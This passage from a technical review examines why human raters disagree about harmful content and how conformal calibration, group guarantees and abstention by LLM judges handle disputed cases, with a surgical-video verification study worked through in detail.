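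*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents data designed to compare groups of raters. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 US raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited for a balance of age and ethnic groups and removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104. The groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but the ranking of the groups depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most when measured by a standard reliability score, and White raters agreed most when measured by the share of the group that gave its most common answer.

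Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed these data together with two collections of toxic and hateful comments. They measured polarisation by how prominent the second peak in the ratings is compared with the main one. In one simulated example, polarisation was 0.62 for all raters, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so gender explained much of the split. They also show that pooling comments before making this comparison can hide the effect of gender. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the combined ratings look the same for both sexes.

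Their method therefore compares, for each comment, the polarisation within a group with the average for random groups of the same size. Gender and race consistently helped to explain polarisation, and the differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious raters. This supports the idea that some disagreement comes from lasting differences between kinds of people. As in the work of Li and colleagues, these could be differences in experience as much as in values.

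Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could not remove all the polarisation in the two comment collections, however they grouped the raters. They suggest that five or six raters per comment may be too few for the relevant group to appear. In the chatbot data they could always find a group that removed the polarisation, but this was close to inevitable because any three raters counted as a group, and among seven people who choose between "yes", "no" and "unsure", at least three must give the same answer. Finding such a group doesn't show that its members have anything else in common.

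Disagreement also depends on what a text is about. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the average disagreement score was 0.30 for posts that mentioned a social group and 0.13 for the rest. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because tired raters should make mistakes about as often on either kind of post. Among hateful posts, however, raters agreed more when a group was mentioned. They seem to recognise an open attack on a group but disagree about when an ordinary mention becomes one. They could disagree because the term "hate speech" has no clear boundary or because they draw the boundary according to their values.

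### Adding raters

With enough raters, the share of votes for a label settles whatever the cause of the disagreement, so we can learn more about the cause from the value it settles on than from its stability. If raters disagreed only because of slips, and slipped 10 percent of the time, the share would settle near 10 or 90 percent. A share that stays near 50 percent would require them to slip almost half the time, which is implausible.

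Large panels from different populations can reach different answers. Aroyo and colleagues had in-house safety experts judge the same 350 conversations as the crowd. One expert gave each verdict and five others verified it. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of conversations. On 30 percent, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4 percent the reverse.

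With 104 raters, the crowd's majority was unlikely to be a fluke except on nearly even splits, so recruiting more people from the same crowd would have changed few of those verdicts. Careless slips are even less likely to explain why the crowd was more lenient than the experts. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if she answered "yes" to any of 16 detailed questions, so if she wrongly ticked "yes" on 1 percent of questions, she would call about 15 percent of entirely safe conversations unsafe. Slips of this kind would make the crowd stricter than the experts.

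The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they are probably right about what the policy forbids, and many of the crowd's verdicts would be errors by that standard. The crowd is the better authority on what the public finds unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence about convergence, though on the somewhat different question of how much damage a wrong answer from an LLM would do. In groups of four questions, 25 graduate students picked the one where a wrong answer would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. Three students judged each of 1,500 groups, and a statistical model combined their choices into one ranking. Several LLMs did the same task. The students' and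 LLMs' rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the correlation increased as more judgments from either side were included. None of 9,999 random reshufflings within the same kinds of question gave a correlation as high.

Individual judgments therefore contain a good deal of noise, and pooling them reveals a shared order. But this order ranks the consequences of mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine, which some people can know more about than others. People may not share such an order for offensive jokes. The statistical model would produce a stable ranking even without a shared order, because it gives every item a single position. If half the judges always put item A above item B and the other half always did the reverse, the model would rank the two items equally, although no judge did.

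People can also agree on a ranking and still disagree about where harm begins, as the stigma annotators partly did. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since the students and the LLMs may overlook the same dangers.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that 20 raters per comment are enough to learn which groups disagree, and that reliability levels off after that. Many datasets have only three to five.

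### How the three kinds mix in harm labels

None of these studies ran all four tests on the same texts, so any estimate must combine figures from different tasks. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning, raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time. If those raters were as consistent as the control group in the Reddit study, slips would account for at most 5.3 points, or about 15 percent of the disagreement. If memory hid half of the inconsistency, that share would be about 30 percent. Careless crowd workers could raise it further.

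Training and clearer questions removed between a third and three quarters of the disagreement about hate speech. That reduction includes some of the slips, as well as missing knowledge, vague wording and deference. The remaining disagreement must include lasting differences in values, along with slips that training did not prevent and cases that the rubric left open.

For ordinary toxicity and hate-speech labels, a plausible guess is that error of both kinds causes about 30 percent of the disagreement, vagueness about 35 percent, and lasting differences in values or strictness about 35 percent. Each figure could easily be off by 15 points. The split between vagueness and values is the least certain, because when raters must choose one answer, we can't tell how many would have accepted either.

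The mix of causes also varies with the text. On the clear cases that Li and colleagues used as a check, raters gave the harmful prompts an average of 92 on a 100-point scale and the benign ones 7, so they disagreed little, and slips could account for much of that disagreement. The raters of the borderline prompts had passed attention checks and had no written policy to apply. Slips probably matter less there, and lasting differences between people may well cause more than half of the disagreement, although some of those differences will be in how people use the scale.

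## Whether a bound on average error protects disputed cases and dissenting groups

A system can stay within a bound on average error and still make most of its errors on the cases people dispute, whatever the reason they disagree. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) present evidence from surgery that this happens systematically, and trace it to how small panels produce labels.

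### Gallbladder videos with three raters

When surgeons remove a gallbladder through small incisions, the complication they fear most is a bile duct injury, which usually results from misidentifying the anatomy. Guidelines recommend that they establish a "critical view of safety" before placing the first clip. One of its three criteria is that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Software could monitor the operation and either confirm that the surgeon has reached this view or prompt another look. A false confirmation is the error that could contribute to an injury.

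Xiang and colleagues used a public collection of 1,000 videos from 54 institutions, each showing the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video, and a video counts as sufficient if at least two of the three marked each criterion as met. Of the 700 training videos, 495 were insufficient, but 135 of these had a pass from one of their three experts. Xiang and colleagues call these 135 videos disputed and the other 360 clear. This use of "disputed" is narrower than in earlier sections because it excludes videos that two experts passed and one did not.

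A fine-tuned image model scores every second of video, and the software confirms a video once its score has stayed at or above a threshold for three seconds. Standard calibration sets the threshold so that, on average, the software confirms at most 10 percent of insufficient videos. In cross-validation on the training videos, it confirmed 9.9 percent of insufficient videos overall, but 20.7 percent of the disputed ones and 5.8 percent of the clear ones.

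The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two. If a share π of the insufficient videos is disputed, then

overall rate = π × disputed rate + (1 − π) × clear rate.

Here π, the share of disputed cases, is 0.27. With the overall error rate fixed at 10 percent, halving the error rate on clear cases from 6 to 3 percent raises the rate on disputed cases from 21 to 29 percent.

Two obvious fixes did little to reduce errors on disputed cases. Bounding the overall error rate with high probability, rather than only on average over calibration sets, lowered the error rate on disputed cases only to 17.8 percent. Counting each disputed error 5 or 11 times as heavily in the calibration loss left it between 16 and 19 percent.

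### Why the most sensitive rule confirms the most disputed videos

Xiang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of how a panel votes. There is a pool of J experts, and Q of them would pass a given video. The panel is a random draw of m experts from the pool, and V of its members pass the video. The chance of v passing votes is then

P(V = v | Q) = (Q choose v) × (J − Q choose m − v) / (J choose m).

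With a panel of three, a video is sufficient if V is 2 or 3, disputed if V is 1 and clear if V is 0. The table gives the chances for two kinds of video when the pool has twenty experts.

| Experts in the pool who would pass the video | Clear | Disputed | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 1.6% |
| 8 of 20 | 19.3% | 46.3% | 34.4% |

Some rules decide from the video alone and confirm a given fraction α of the insufficient videos, so that P(confirm | V ≤ 1) = α. One of these rules confirms the videos with the highest Q, and confirms videos at the cut-off at random, as needed to reach α exactly. By Theorem 1, this rule has the highest sensitivity, P(confirm | V ≥ 2), of all these rules, and also the highest rate of disputed false confirmations, P(confirm | V = 1).

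The table shows why. Suppose α permits 100 false confirmations. If they all fall on videos that 8 of the 20 experts would pass, the rule also makes about 52 correct confirmations, and about 71 of the false ones are disputed. If they all fall on videos that only 2 experts would pass, the rule makes fewer than 2 correct confirmations, and about 27 of the false ones are disputed. The number of correct confirmations per false one and the disputed share of false ones both rise with Q. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on maximising detections for a fixed allowance of errors, therefore implies that the same ranking of videos maximises both rates.

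This rule's disputed rate is therefore also at least α, and its clear rate is at most α. Three votes per video aren't enough to determine the exact distribution of Q, so Xiang and colleagues searched all the distributions that would reproduce the training votes. At α = 0.1, the ideal rule's disputed rate was between 17 and 31 percent under all of them. The calculation treats the observed vote shares as exact, but the lower limit is far enough above 10 percent that this probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

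Real software doesn't know Q. Theorem 2 covers a recogniser whose score is

S = η(Q) + σZ,

where η is an increasing function, Z is random noise from a normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. For each σ, the threshold keeps the overall false-confirmation rate at α. As σ falls, the sensitivity doesn't fall, but neither does the disputed rate, while the clear rate doesn't rise. With enormous noise the score contains no information, so every group has the rate α. In the version of the model that the researchers fitted to the training votes, the disputed rate climbs from 13 percent for a weak recogniser to 30 percent for a perfect one.

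The evidence for Theorem 2 in practice is weaker. Across eleven recognisers, better accuracy went with a higher disputed rate, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two recognisers falsely confirmed more disputed videos, 12 against 8. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only compares noisier and less noisy versions of the same score. Still, a company that buys a better classifier can't assume that it will handle disputed cases worse, only that accuracy alone won't protect them.

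### The certified rule

Xiang and colleagues replace the single average with a list of error rates that must all stay below α. The list contains the false-confirmation rate for all insufficient videos, for the disputed ones, and for the insufficient videos of six large groups defined by country or by the vendor of the recording device. It also contains the rate of premature confirmations, which come before most of the panel could see the critical view. The calibration then works as follows:

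1. For a candidate threshold, count the errors N in each group of n calibration videos.
2. Compute the probability of N or fewer errors in n independent trials if the true error rate were α. A small value is evidence that the true rate is lower.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and relax it for as long as this probability is at most δ in every group. The last threshold that passes becomes the threshold for all videos.

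With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every rate on the list is then at most α. The calibration needs no correction for the number of groups, because a threshold that is too lenient for some group can be accepted only if that group's own test gives a misleading result, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof requires independent draws from one source and a model that didn't learn from the calibration labels.

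A group with too few calibration videos fails even if none of them gets a false confirmation. With n videos and no false confirmations, the probability in step 2 is (1 − α)ⁿ. At α = 0.1, this is 0.109 for 21 videos and 0.098 for 22, so a group needs at least 22 when δ = 0.1. With the same δ, it needs 45 at α = 0.05 and 230 at α = 0.01. If any group on the list has fewer videos than required, the software never confirms anything. Another public collection of gallbladder videos had only 20 disputed cases in its development data, too few for α = 0.1.

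Above the minimum, a group's size determines the safety margin. With 135 disputed videos, the test permits at most 8 false confirmations, or 5.9 percent. An ordinary conformal threshold for the same group, whose guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, would permit 12.

### The locked test

Before downloading the labels of the 300 test videos, the researchers fixed the models, thresholds and planned analyses and recorded digital fingerprints of the files. No outside party timestamped this record. The researchers then ran the final test on the videos once, with α = δ = 0.1.

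| | Standard calibration | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| All insufficient videos falsely confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed, and not prematurely | 35% | 10% |
| Correct confirmations | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

The standard threshold's error rate was 10.5 percent overall, close to its target, but 20.5 percent for disputed videos. If the true disputed rate were 10 percent, a result this high would have probability 0.037. The evidence that the certified rule meets its limit is weaker, since 2 errors in 39 are compatible with a true rate of up to 15 percent. The formal guarantee also doesn't cover the test exactly, because the test videos had fewer disputed cases than the training videos, and videos from the same hospital are not independent. In a reassuring further check on the training data, the researchers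 left each vendor or country group out of the calibration in turn and counted the disputed false confirmations in that group. The certified rule made 12 in 238 chances, compared with 49 for standard calibration.

Protecting disputed videos reduced timely confirmations from 35 to 10 percent of sufficient videos, because the model's scores separate the two groups poorly. A random sufficient video scored higher than a random disputed one only 69 percent of the time. Counting premature confirmations, the certified rule confirmed 13 percent of the sufficient test videos. Even the best threshold within the disputed limit, chosen with hindsight, would have confirmed only 24 percent.

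Part of the remaining loss comes from requiring the limits to hold with high probability. A threshold that protected each group only on average also confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos, and it confirmed 18 percent of the sufficient ones in time. But it broke one of its limits in 32 percent of simulated recalibrations, versus 1.6 percent for the certified rule.

On the test videos, confirmations from the certified rule were no more reliable than those from the standard threshold. About half were correct in each case. The rule limits how many insufficient videos get a confirmation, but that doesn't determine what share of confirmations are correct.

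### What carries over to panels on harmfulness

Xiang and colleagues say their two theorems are not specific to surgery. In a content filter, letting a text through corresponds to confirming a video. Suppose three raters judge each text, and a company calibrates the filter so that at most 10 percent of the texts that most raters call harmful get through. Those that do will tend to be texts that one rater called harmless.

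The error rate on disputed cases may exceed the overall limit α by less for harm judgments than in surgery, because people disagree more about harm. If a share π of cases is disputed, the error rate on them can't exceed α/π, because a higher rate would push the average above α even with no errors elsewhere. At α = 0.1, this allows an error rate of up to 37 percent on disputed cases when π = 0.27, but at most 20 percent if raters split on half of the texts labelled "harmful".

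The certified rule also carries over if the company keeps the individual votes and has at least 22 split texts with a "harmful" majority. But it doesn't protect the raters who lost the vote, because it judges the software by the majority's verdict on close cases. Two experts passed 90 of the training videos while a third did not, and the software is counted as correct when it confirms those videos. If one rater in three calls a comment harmful, letting it through also counts as correct, no matter how often the objection comes from the same kind of person.

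In surgery there is a reason to accept this. The number of structures entering the gallbladder is a fact about the patient's body, and the panel's majority vote is evidence of it. In all eight disputed videos that the standard threshold falsely confirmed, most of the panel judged that either the criterion about the two structures or another about clearing tissue was not met. The researchers have no data on injuries and define a false confirmation only by the panel's verdict, but that verdict is about something that exists independently of the panel. A two-to-one vote on a religious joke is not evidence of any comparable fact.

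The difference matters more as models improve. Under the fitted model, most of the expert pool would also reject 56 percent of the disputed videos that a recogniser like theirs wrongly confirms. For a perfect recogniser, this falls to 23 percent, so in most of its disputed "errors" at least half of the pool would have passed the video, and the panel of three was unrepresentative. Xiang and colleagues argue that such confirmations are still unacceptable because they override many experts. That is reasonable for a check made before a surgeon cuts, but for a filter that predicts public opinion very well, the same constraint would mostly enforce the chance selection of the panel. A larger panel would work better there.

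The panel model also assumes that each text has a single position between "nobody objects" and "everybody objects", and that panels are drawn at random from one pool. The researchers extend the theorems to a fixed panel whose members differ in strictness, but not to random panels of such raters. People who label hate speech may differ in this way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which three annotators had disagreed about the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words as their reason, which suggests that they noticed the same things but drew the line in different places.

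Other evidence doesn't fit a single ordering of raters or texts. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the group a text is about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated texts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women as more toxic than members did, but they rated texts targeting some other groups as less toxic.

### Guarantees for groups of texts

A more general way to protect part of the data is to require the bound to hold within each group of inputs, such as comments about religion or comments in a dialect. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says such guarantees can ease the practical limitations of average coverage. The basic method sets a separate threshold for each group, so the system must know which group a new text belongs to.

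A guarantee for each group also requires enough examples from each group. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) apply the usual risk-control rule within each group, so each group needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration texts, or nine at α = 0.1. A smaller group always gets the most cautious setting. They show that any fixed rule has to be this cautious if it must be valid for all possible data and doesn't borrow information from other groups. For example, suppose a group has six calibration texts and none of them causes an error even at a lenient setting. The new text might still be one that only the most cautious setting handles correctly. If exactly one of the seven texts is like that, the chance that it is the new one is 1/7, or about 14 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent limit. The certified rule's minimum of 22 is higher because its guarantee has to hold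 for the particular calibration set.

Overlapping groups make the shortage worse. Ten yes/no features of a text create 1,024 combinations, which would take at least 9,216 calibration texts at nine each. One way to avoid this is to keep the ten overlapping groups and let the thresholds combine. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, prove that their method covers the label with probability at least 1 − α in every group, and at most

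1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of texts).

With ten groups and 999 calibration texts, the upper limit on coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of all texts is 100 percent, so the guarantee permits prediction sets that are much too large for that group. With 9,999 calibration texts, the limit is 91 percent.

Groups can also depend on the label. A new text's label is unknown, but the system can test each candidate label against the threshold for the group the text would belong to if that label were right. In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) combine this with overlapping groups and uncertain membership, such as a 70 percent chance that the writer uses a certain dialect. Their guarantee is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the data grow. They tested the method on toxic comments, among other tasks.

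Disputes over a new text are harder to handle because the software has no votes to use and must predict whether raters will disagree, which works only moderately well. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between the model's lack of confidence and disagreement among raters. The correlation rose to 0.60 when Yadav asked the model separately about insults, threats and four other kinds of toxicity and measured how undecided those answers were. However, the sample contained unusually many contested comments, and the gain shrank or vanished for other samples and models. Xiang and colleagues tried raising the threshold for videos on which they predicted disagreement, but the software then confirmed fewer sufficient videos than it did with one protected threshold for all videos.

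A threshold for texts that a model predicts will be disputed also gives a guarantee only for those texts, and raters may dispute others. The certified rule doesn't need this prediction because it applies the strictest threshold required by any group to every text. The company then needs the votes only for calibration, but the rule treats easy texts as cautiously as hard ones.

Fairness does not always require equal coverage for each group. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposed equal coverage as a standard for protected groups, with larger prediction sets showing where a model is less certain. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) instead requires equal coverage among members of different groups who have the same label, and finds that the two standards are generally incompatible. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues,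 2024) reports experiments in which people made decisions with the help of prediction sets. Equalising coverage made the outcomes more unequal across groups than guaranteeing coverage only on average did, and the paper suggests equalising set sizes instead.

These groups all consist of inputs or the people the inputs describe. A company can certify 90 percent coverage for comments about Muslims using only labels from raters who aren't Muslim. The certificate would be valid, but Muslim readers might still reject many of the verdicts.

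### Guarantees for groups of raters

With enough data and a cautious enough threshold, a company can keep error within the bound for any number of text groups at once, because each text has one label to match. But groups of raters judge the same text, and if two groups reach opposite verdicts, one yes/no answer can't match both.

Let two groups of raters, A and B, hold opposite verdicts on a share s of the items that a system answers. On each of those items, the system contradicts exactly one group. On the other items it contradicts neither group or both. Write a and b for the shares of answered items on which it contradicts A and B, and d for the share on which it contradicts both. Then

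a + b = s + 2d ≥ s,

so the larger of a and b is at least s/2. If the groups are opposed on 30 percent of the answered items, the system contradicts one of them on at least 15 percent. A 10 percent bound for both groups is possible only if s is at most 0.2, and at exactly 0.2 the system must divide its verdicts evenly between the groups and make no mistake where they agree.

More calibration data or a better model can't change this, because it follows from arithmetic alone. Deciding by coin toss doesn't help either, because each toss still goes against one group. The result also holds when the groups aren't unanimous. Suppose 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B call a text harmful. The verdict "harmful" contradicts 30 percent of A and 70 percent of B, and "harmless" contradicts 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B. The two shares add up to 100 percent under either verdict, as they do when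 each group is unanimous.

A system can meet a bound on average error even if one group finds it wrong more often than the bound allows. Suppose group A makes up 70 percent of the reference population and group B 30 percent, and they give opposite verdicts on a fifth of the texts. A system that always sides with A matches the majority, so its error rate against voted labels from large panels is zero. Its error rate against a randomly drawn rater is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent, which is also within a 10 percent limit. But members of B find it wrong on 20 percent of all texts. Certifying the majority's verdict on disputed texts would tie the system even more firmly to A's verdicts.

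If the company counts only harmful texts that get through as errors, it can bound that error for both groups by calibrating on each group's labels separately and using the stricter threshold. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had rules of their own that flagged texts the majority had labelled safe. It similarly suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's policy.

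But a filter that blocks whatever either group calls harmful makes the opposite error, because it also blocks texts that one group considers harmless. If A and B disagree on 30 percent of texts, and each is the stricter side on half of them, the filter will block 15 percent of all texts against A's judgment and another 15 percent against B's. *ModelCitizens* includes outsiders who gave higher toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group did, so a filter that also follows outsiders can silence the people it is supposed to protect.

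Prediction sets avoid contradicting either side of a disagreement by including both labels. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) build one set that is valid for several sources of data, such as different hospitals. They calibrate on each source separately and return every label in any of the resulting sets. If the sources are two groups of raters, A and B, and calibrating on A gives {harmful} while calibrating on B gives {harmless}, the system returns both labels. The final set contains the label a random member of A would give with probability at least 1 − α. The same holds for B and for any mixture of the two, even if no one knows which group will judge the text.

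By the counting argument, with s = 0.3 and α = 0.1, opposed texts with single-label sets can make up at most 20 percent of all texts, so at least another 10 percent need both labels. For a yes/no question, a set with both labels gives no verdict, and somebody else has to decide.

A site can avoid the limit by giving different people different verdicts. If readers choose between a filter calibrated to A and one calibrated to B, each filter has to match only one group, and both can meet a 10 percent bound however large s is. This works for what appears in a reader's own feed, but not when moderators must decide whether to delete a post for everyone.

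## Whether abstaining on disputed questions rescues the guarantee

If no single verdict can satisfy people who disagree, a system can answer only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Its owner then certifies the error rate only on the cases it answers. Researchers have developed this approach most fully for LLM judges that compare two texts, where they call it selective evaluation.

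### Answering only when confident

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a judge pick the better of two texts only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the judge then agrees with the human label on a share of at least 1 − α of the cases it answers.

The error rate among answered cases can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, so ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply. Jung and colleagues test one threshold after another instead:

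1. Start with a strict threshold. Count the calibration cases that the judge answers and the errors among them.
2. Find the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ. This is the exact binomial upper bound.
3. If the bound is at most α, relax the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

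Suppose α = δ = 0.1. If the judge answers 60 cases with 1 error, the bound is about 6.3 percent and the search continues. At 100 cases with 5 errors, the bound is 9.1 percent, which still passes. At 140 cases with 10 errors, the bound is 10.8 percent, so the search stops and the judge uses the second threshold.

This is called fixed-sequence testing, and it works like the search in the certified rule for the gallbladder videos. It needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because it can accept an overly lenient threshold only if the first such threshold passes its test by chance. The proof holds for any confidence score, but a poor score makes the search stop early, so the judge answers few cases.

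Jung and colleagues use "simulated annotators" to get a better confidence score. They show the judge a few past choices by one real annotator, ask for its verdict, and repeat this for up to five annotators. Confidence is the average probability of the leading answer, so it is low when examples from different people lead the judge to different answers. For GPT-4 Turbo judging summaries, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039.

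The name slightly overstates how much the annotators' choices matter. When the researchers replaced those choices with random ones, the calibration error was still only 0.079, so about three quarters of the improvement came from varying the prompt. A threshold depends more on how well confidence ranks the cases than on calibration error. Random choices gave almost none of the gain in ranking on summaries but most of it on general chat questions.

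### The summarisation test and its successors

In the main test, the judges compared summaries that several people had rated. Mistral-7B judged every case first. Its low-confidence cases went to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and those that still had low confidence went to GPT-4 Turbo. With a target of 90 percent agreement, δ = 0.1 and 500 calibration examples, the three models answered 55.7 percent of cases. They met the target in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data, about as often as the theorem requires.

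The binomial test only slightly reduced the share of cases answered. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo alone answered 57.7 percent of cases at the threshold where its error on the calibration examples was just under 10 percent, but it met the target in only 47.5 percent of the splits.

When an example had several ratings, the label was the majority vote, so the guarantee for summaries concerns agreement with the majority.

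The models in this test are old by now, and even its main successor, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), uses open models from 2024 as judges. *SCOPE* asks the judge about each pair of texts in both orders and averages the two probabilities, because LLMs often favour whichever text comes first. In calibration, each correct verdict that the judge gives counts −α, each error counts 1 − α, and the sum must be −1 or less. At α = 0.1 this permits 9 errors among 100 answered cases, compared with 5 under the binomial bound, because *SCOPE* aims to limit only the average error over calibration sets.

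The stated guarantee doesn't hold for every confidence score. Suppose there are four comparisons, and the judge is wrong only about the one it is most confident of. Three are chosen at random for calibration at α = 0.5, and the fourth is the new case. If the new case is the one the judge gets wrong, the three correct verdicts add up to −1.5, so the method accepts everything, including the error. If the new case is one the judge gets right, the sum never drops below −0.5 and the method answers nothing. The method is therefore wrong on every new case it answers. Real confidence scores rarely rank errors this badly, and with 1,000 calibration examples the average error was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent.

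At that 10 percent target, the share of cases answered ranged from 24.6 percent for the smallest model on one benchmark to 98.3 percent for a larger model on another. Tightening the target to 5 percent cut the share answered by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the benchmark MT-Bench from 54.3 percent to 7.2 percent. Badshah and colleagues also removed all ties from the data first. A tie often means that either answer is acceptable, so the certified rates describe a less disputed set of cases than a judge would meet in use.

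*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* extends selective evaluation to a choice among 5, 10 or 20 candidates, where agreement often no longer rises with confidence. For one 72-billion-parameter judge, raising the confidence threshold lowered agreement in 14 percent of comparisons between thresholds with 5 candidates and in 34 percent with 20. The paper's method therefore draws up a conformal shortlist first and lets the judge choose from it only if one candidate is clearly ahead. With a 5 percent error rate at each stage, the guaranteed agreement is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, provided that the shortlists for the answered cases are no worse than the others. The method assumes that every question has exactly one answer that people like best.

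*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) deals with factual questions. When the judge is unsure, it searches the web. It flags the case for human review only if it is still unsure afterwards. Searching makes sense when the judge lacks a fact, but a search can't settle which of two sincere moral verdicts it should prefer.

### The floor on disagreement

Better judges can get closer to the majority's answers, but no judge can agree with people who contradict each other. For a given item, let p(y) be the share of raters who would give answer y. A system that answers v disagrees with a randomly drawn rater with probability 1 − p(v), which is at least 1 − max p(y). Averaged over the answered items, this gives

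disagreement with a random rater ≥ average of (1 − largest vote share).

The right-hand side is a floor for every possible system. In the earlier population, where raters are unanimous on 60 percent of items and split 70 to 30 on the rest, a system that answers everything has a floor of 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent. If it abstains on a share a of all items, and picks only split ones, the floor becomes

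0.3 × (0.4 − a) / (1 − a).

A system that has the exact vote share for every item and always picks the majority label must still abstain on 10 percent of items (a = 0.10) to meet a 10 percent error bound, and on 28 percent (a = 0.28) to meet a 5 percent bound. If errors are measured against the majority label instead, the same system makes none and has no reason to abstain.

Abstention also loosens the earlier limit for two groups of raters who give opposite verdicts. If they disagree on 30 percent of texts, a system must abstain on at least 12.5 percent of all texts to keep its error rate on the rest within 10 percent for both groups.

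For a yes/no question, the error floor lies between half the rate at which two random raters disagree and the full rate. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI replies, pairs of annotators who applied a written rubric agreed 88.9 percent of the time, which suggests a floor between 5.6 and 11.1 percent. The LLM judge disagreed with individual annotators 13.3 percent of the time, so much of its apparent error may have been unavoidable. The human agreement rate is based on only 90 comparisons.

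Jung and colleagues also tested their method on chatbot conversations, each labeled with one person's choice, and then collected three to five more ratings per item. On the items that the judges answered at a 90 percent target, the most popular answer had 90.2 percent of the votes on average. Even a judge that always chose that answer would disagree with a random panel member 9.8 percent of the time, so a judge could meet the target only by choosing it almost every time. Such small panels overstate the majority's share, so the lowest possible disagreement rate with those annotators may be higher than 9.8 percent.

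A company that wants its bound to cover individual raters can calibrate on one randomly chosen rating per item. The binomial test works as before. If the floor is above α at every threshold, usually no threshold will pass, and the judge will abstain on every item.

### Intervals and sets for graded verdicts

Instead of abstaining, a judge that grades texts from 1 to 5 can give a vague answer in the form of a range of grades. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* and *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* both did this for news summaries from the same public collection, with GPT-4o mini among the judges. All the results below met a 90 percent coverage target. A full set has five grades, and a full interval, from 1 to 5, is four points wide.

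| Criterion | Grades per set, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Interval width in points, in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.17 | 2.09 |
| Coherence | 4.51 | 2.87 |
| Consistency with the article | 4.76 | 1.15 |
| Fluency | 4.99 | 1.44 |

The sets for fluency contain practically every grade, and the other three judges in the first study did little better, with average set sizes from 4.76 to 4.99. A user who sees such a set learns that the judge's grade doesn't help predict the human one. The second column rules out disagreement between people about fluency as the explanation. With a different conformal method, fluency and consistency had the narrowest intervals.

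The first method includes every grade within a fixed distance of the judge's grade, and the distance is the same for all summaries. Nearly all the summaries were fluent. If people mostly gave them a 5 and the judge a 3, the distance would have to be 2, and the set around a 3 would run from 1 to 5. The second method learns from data which human grades tend to go with the judge's output, so it can place a narrow interval near the top of the scale. Both results are valid, and the difference between them has little to do with how much people disagree.

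The first method also makes set size a poor signal for referral. With a distance of 2, a grade of 3 always produces a set of all five grades and a grade of 5 always produces a set of three, regardless of the summary. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* recommends trusting the judge when the set has at most two grades and considering human annotation when it has all five. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.58 between set size and the judge's error, which pools four criteria with very different sets. Within single criteria, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34.

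Even the better method produces wide intervals on other tasks. For machine-written reasoning, the method in the table produced intervals 3.0 to 3.8 points wide, and most narrower methods missed the 90 percent target. *Robust Conformal Consensus* merges the intervals of several judges and recalibrates the result on human grades. The methods that reliably reached 90 percent again had the widest intervals. The merging step gives less weight to judges that often differ from the others, so it treats dissent as a sign of unreliability.

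In all these studies, the label for each summary is the average of three ratings. If three people rate a summary 1, 5 and 5, the average is 3.67. An interval from 3.2 to 4.1 contains that average but none of the three ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests using the midpoint of the interval as an improved score. The midpoint may well be closer to the average, but using it removes any remaining sign that the raters disagreed.

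### Whether confidence finds the disputed cases

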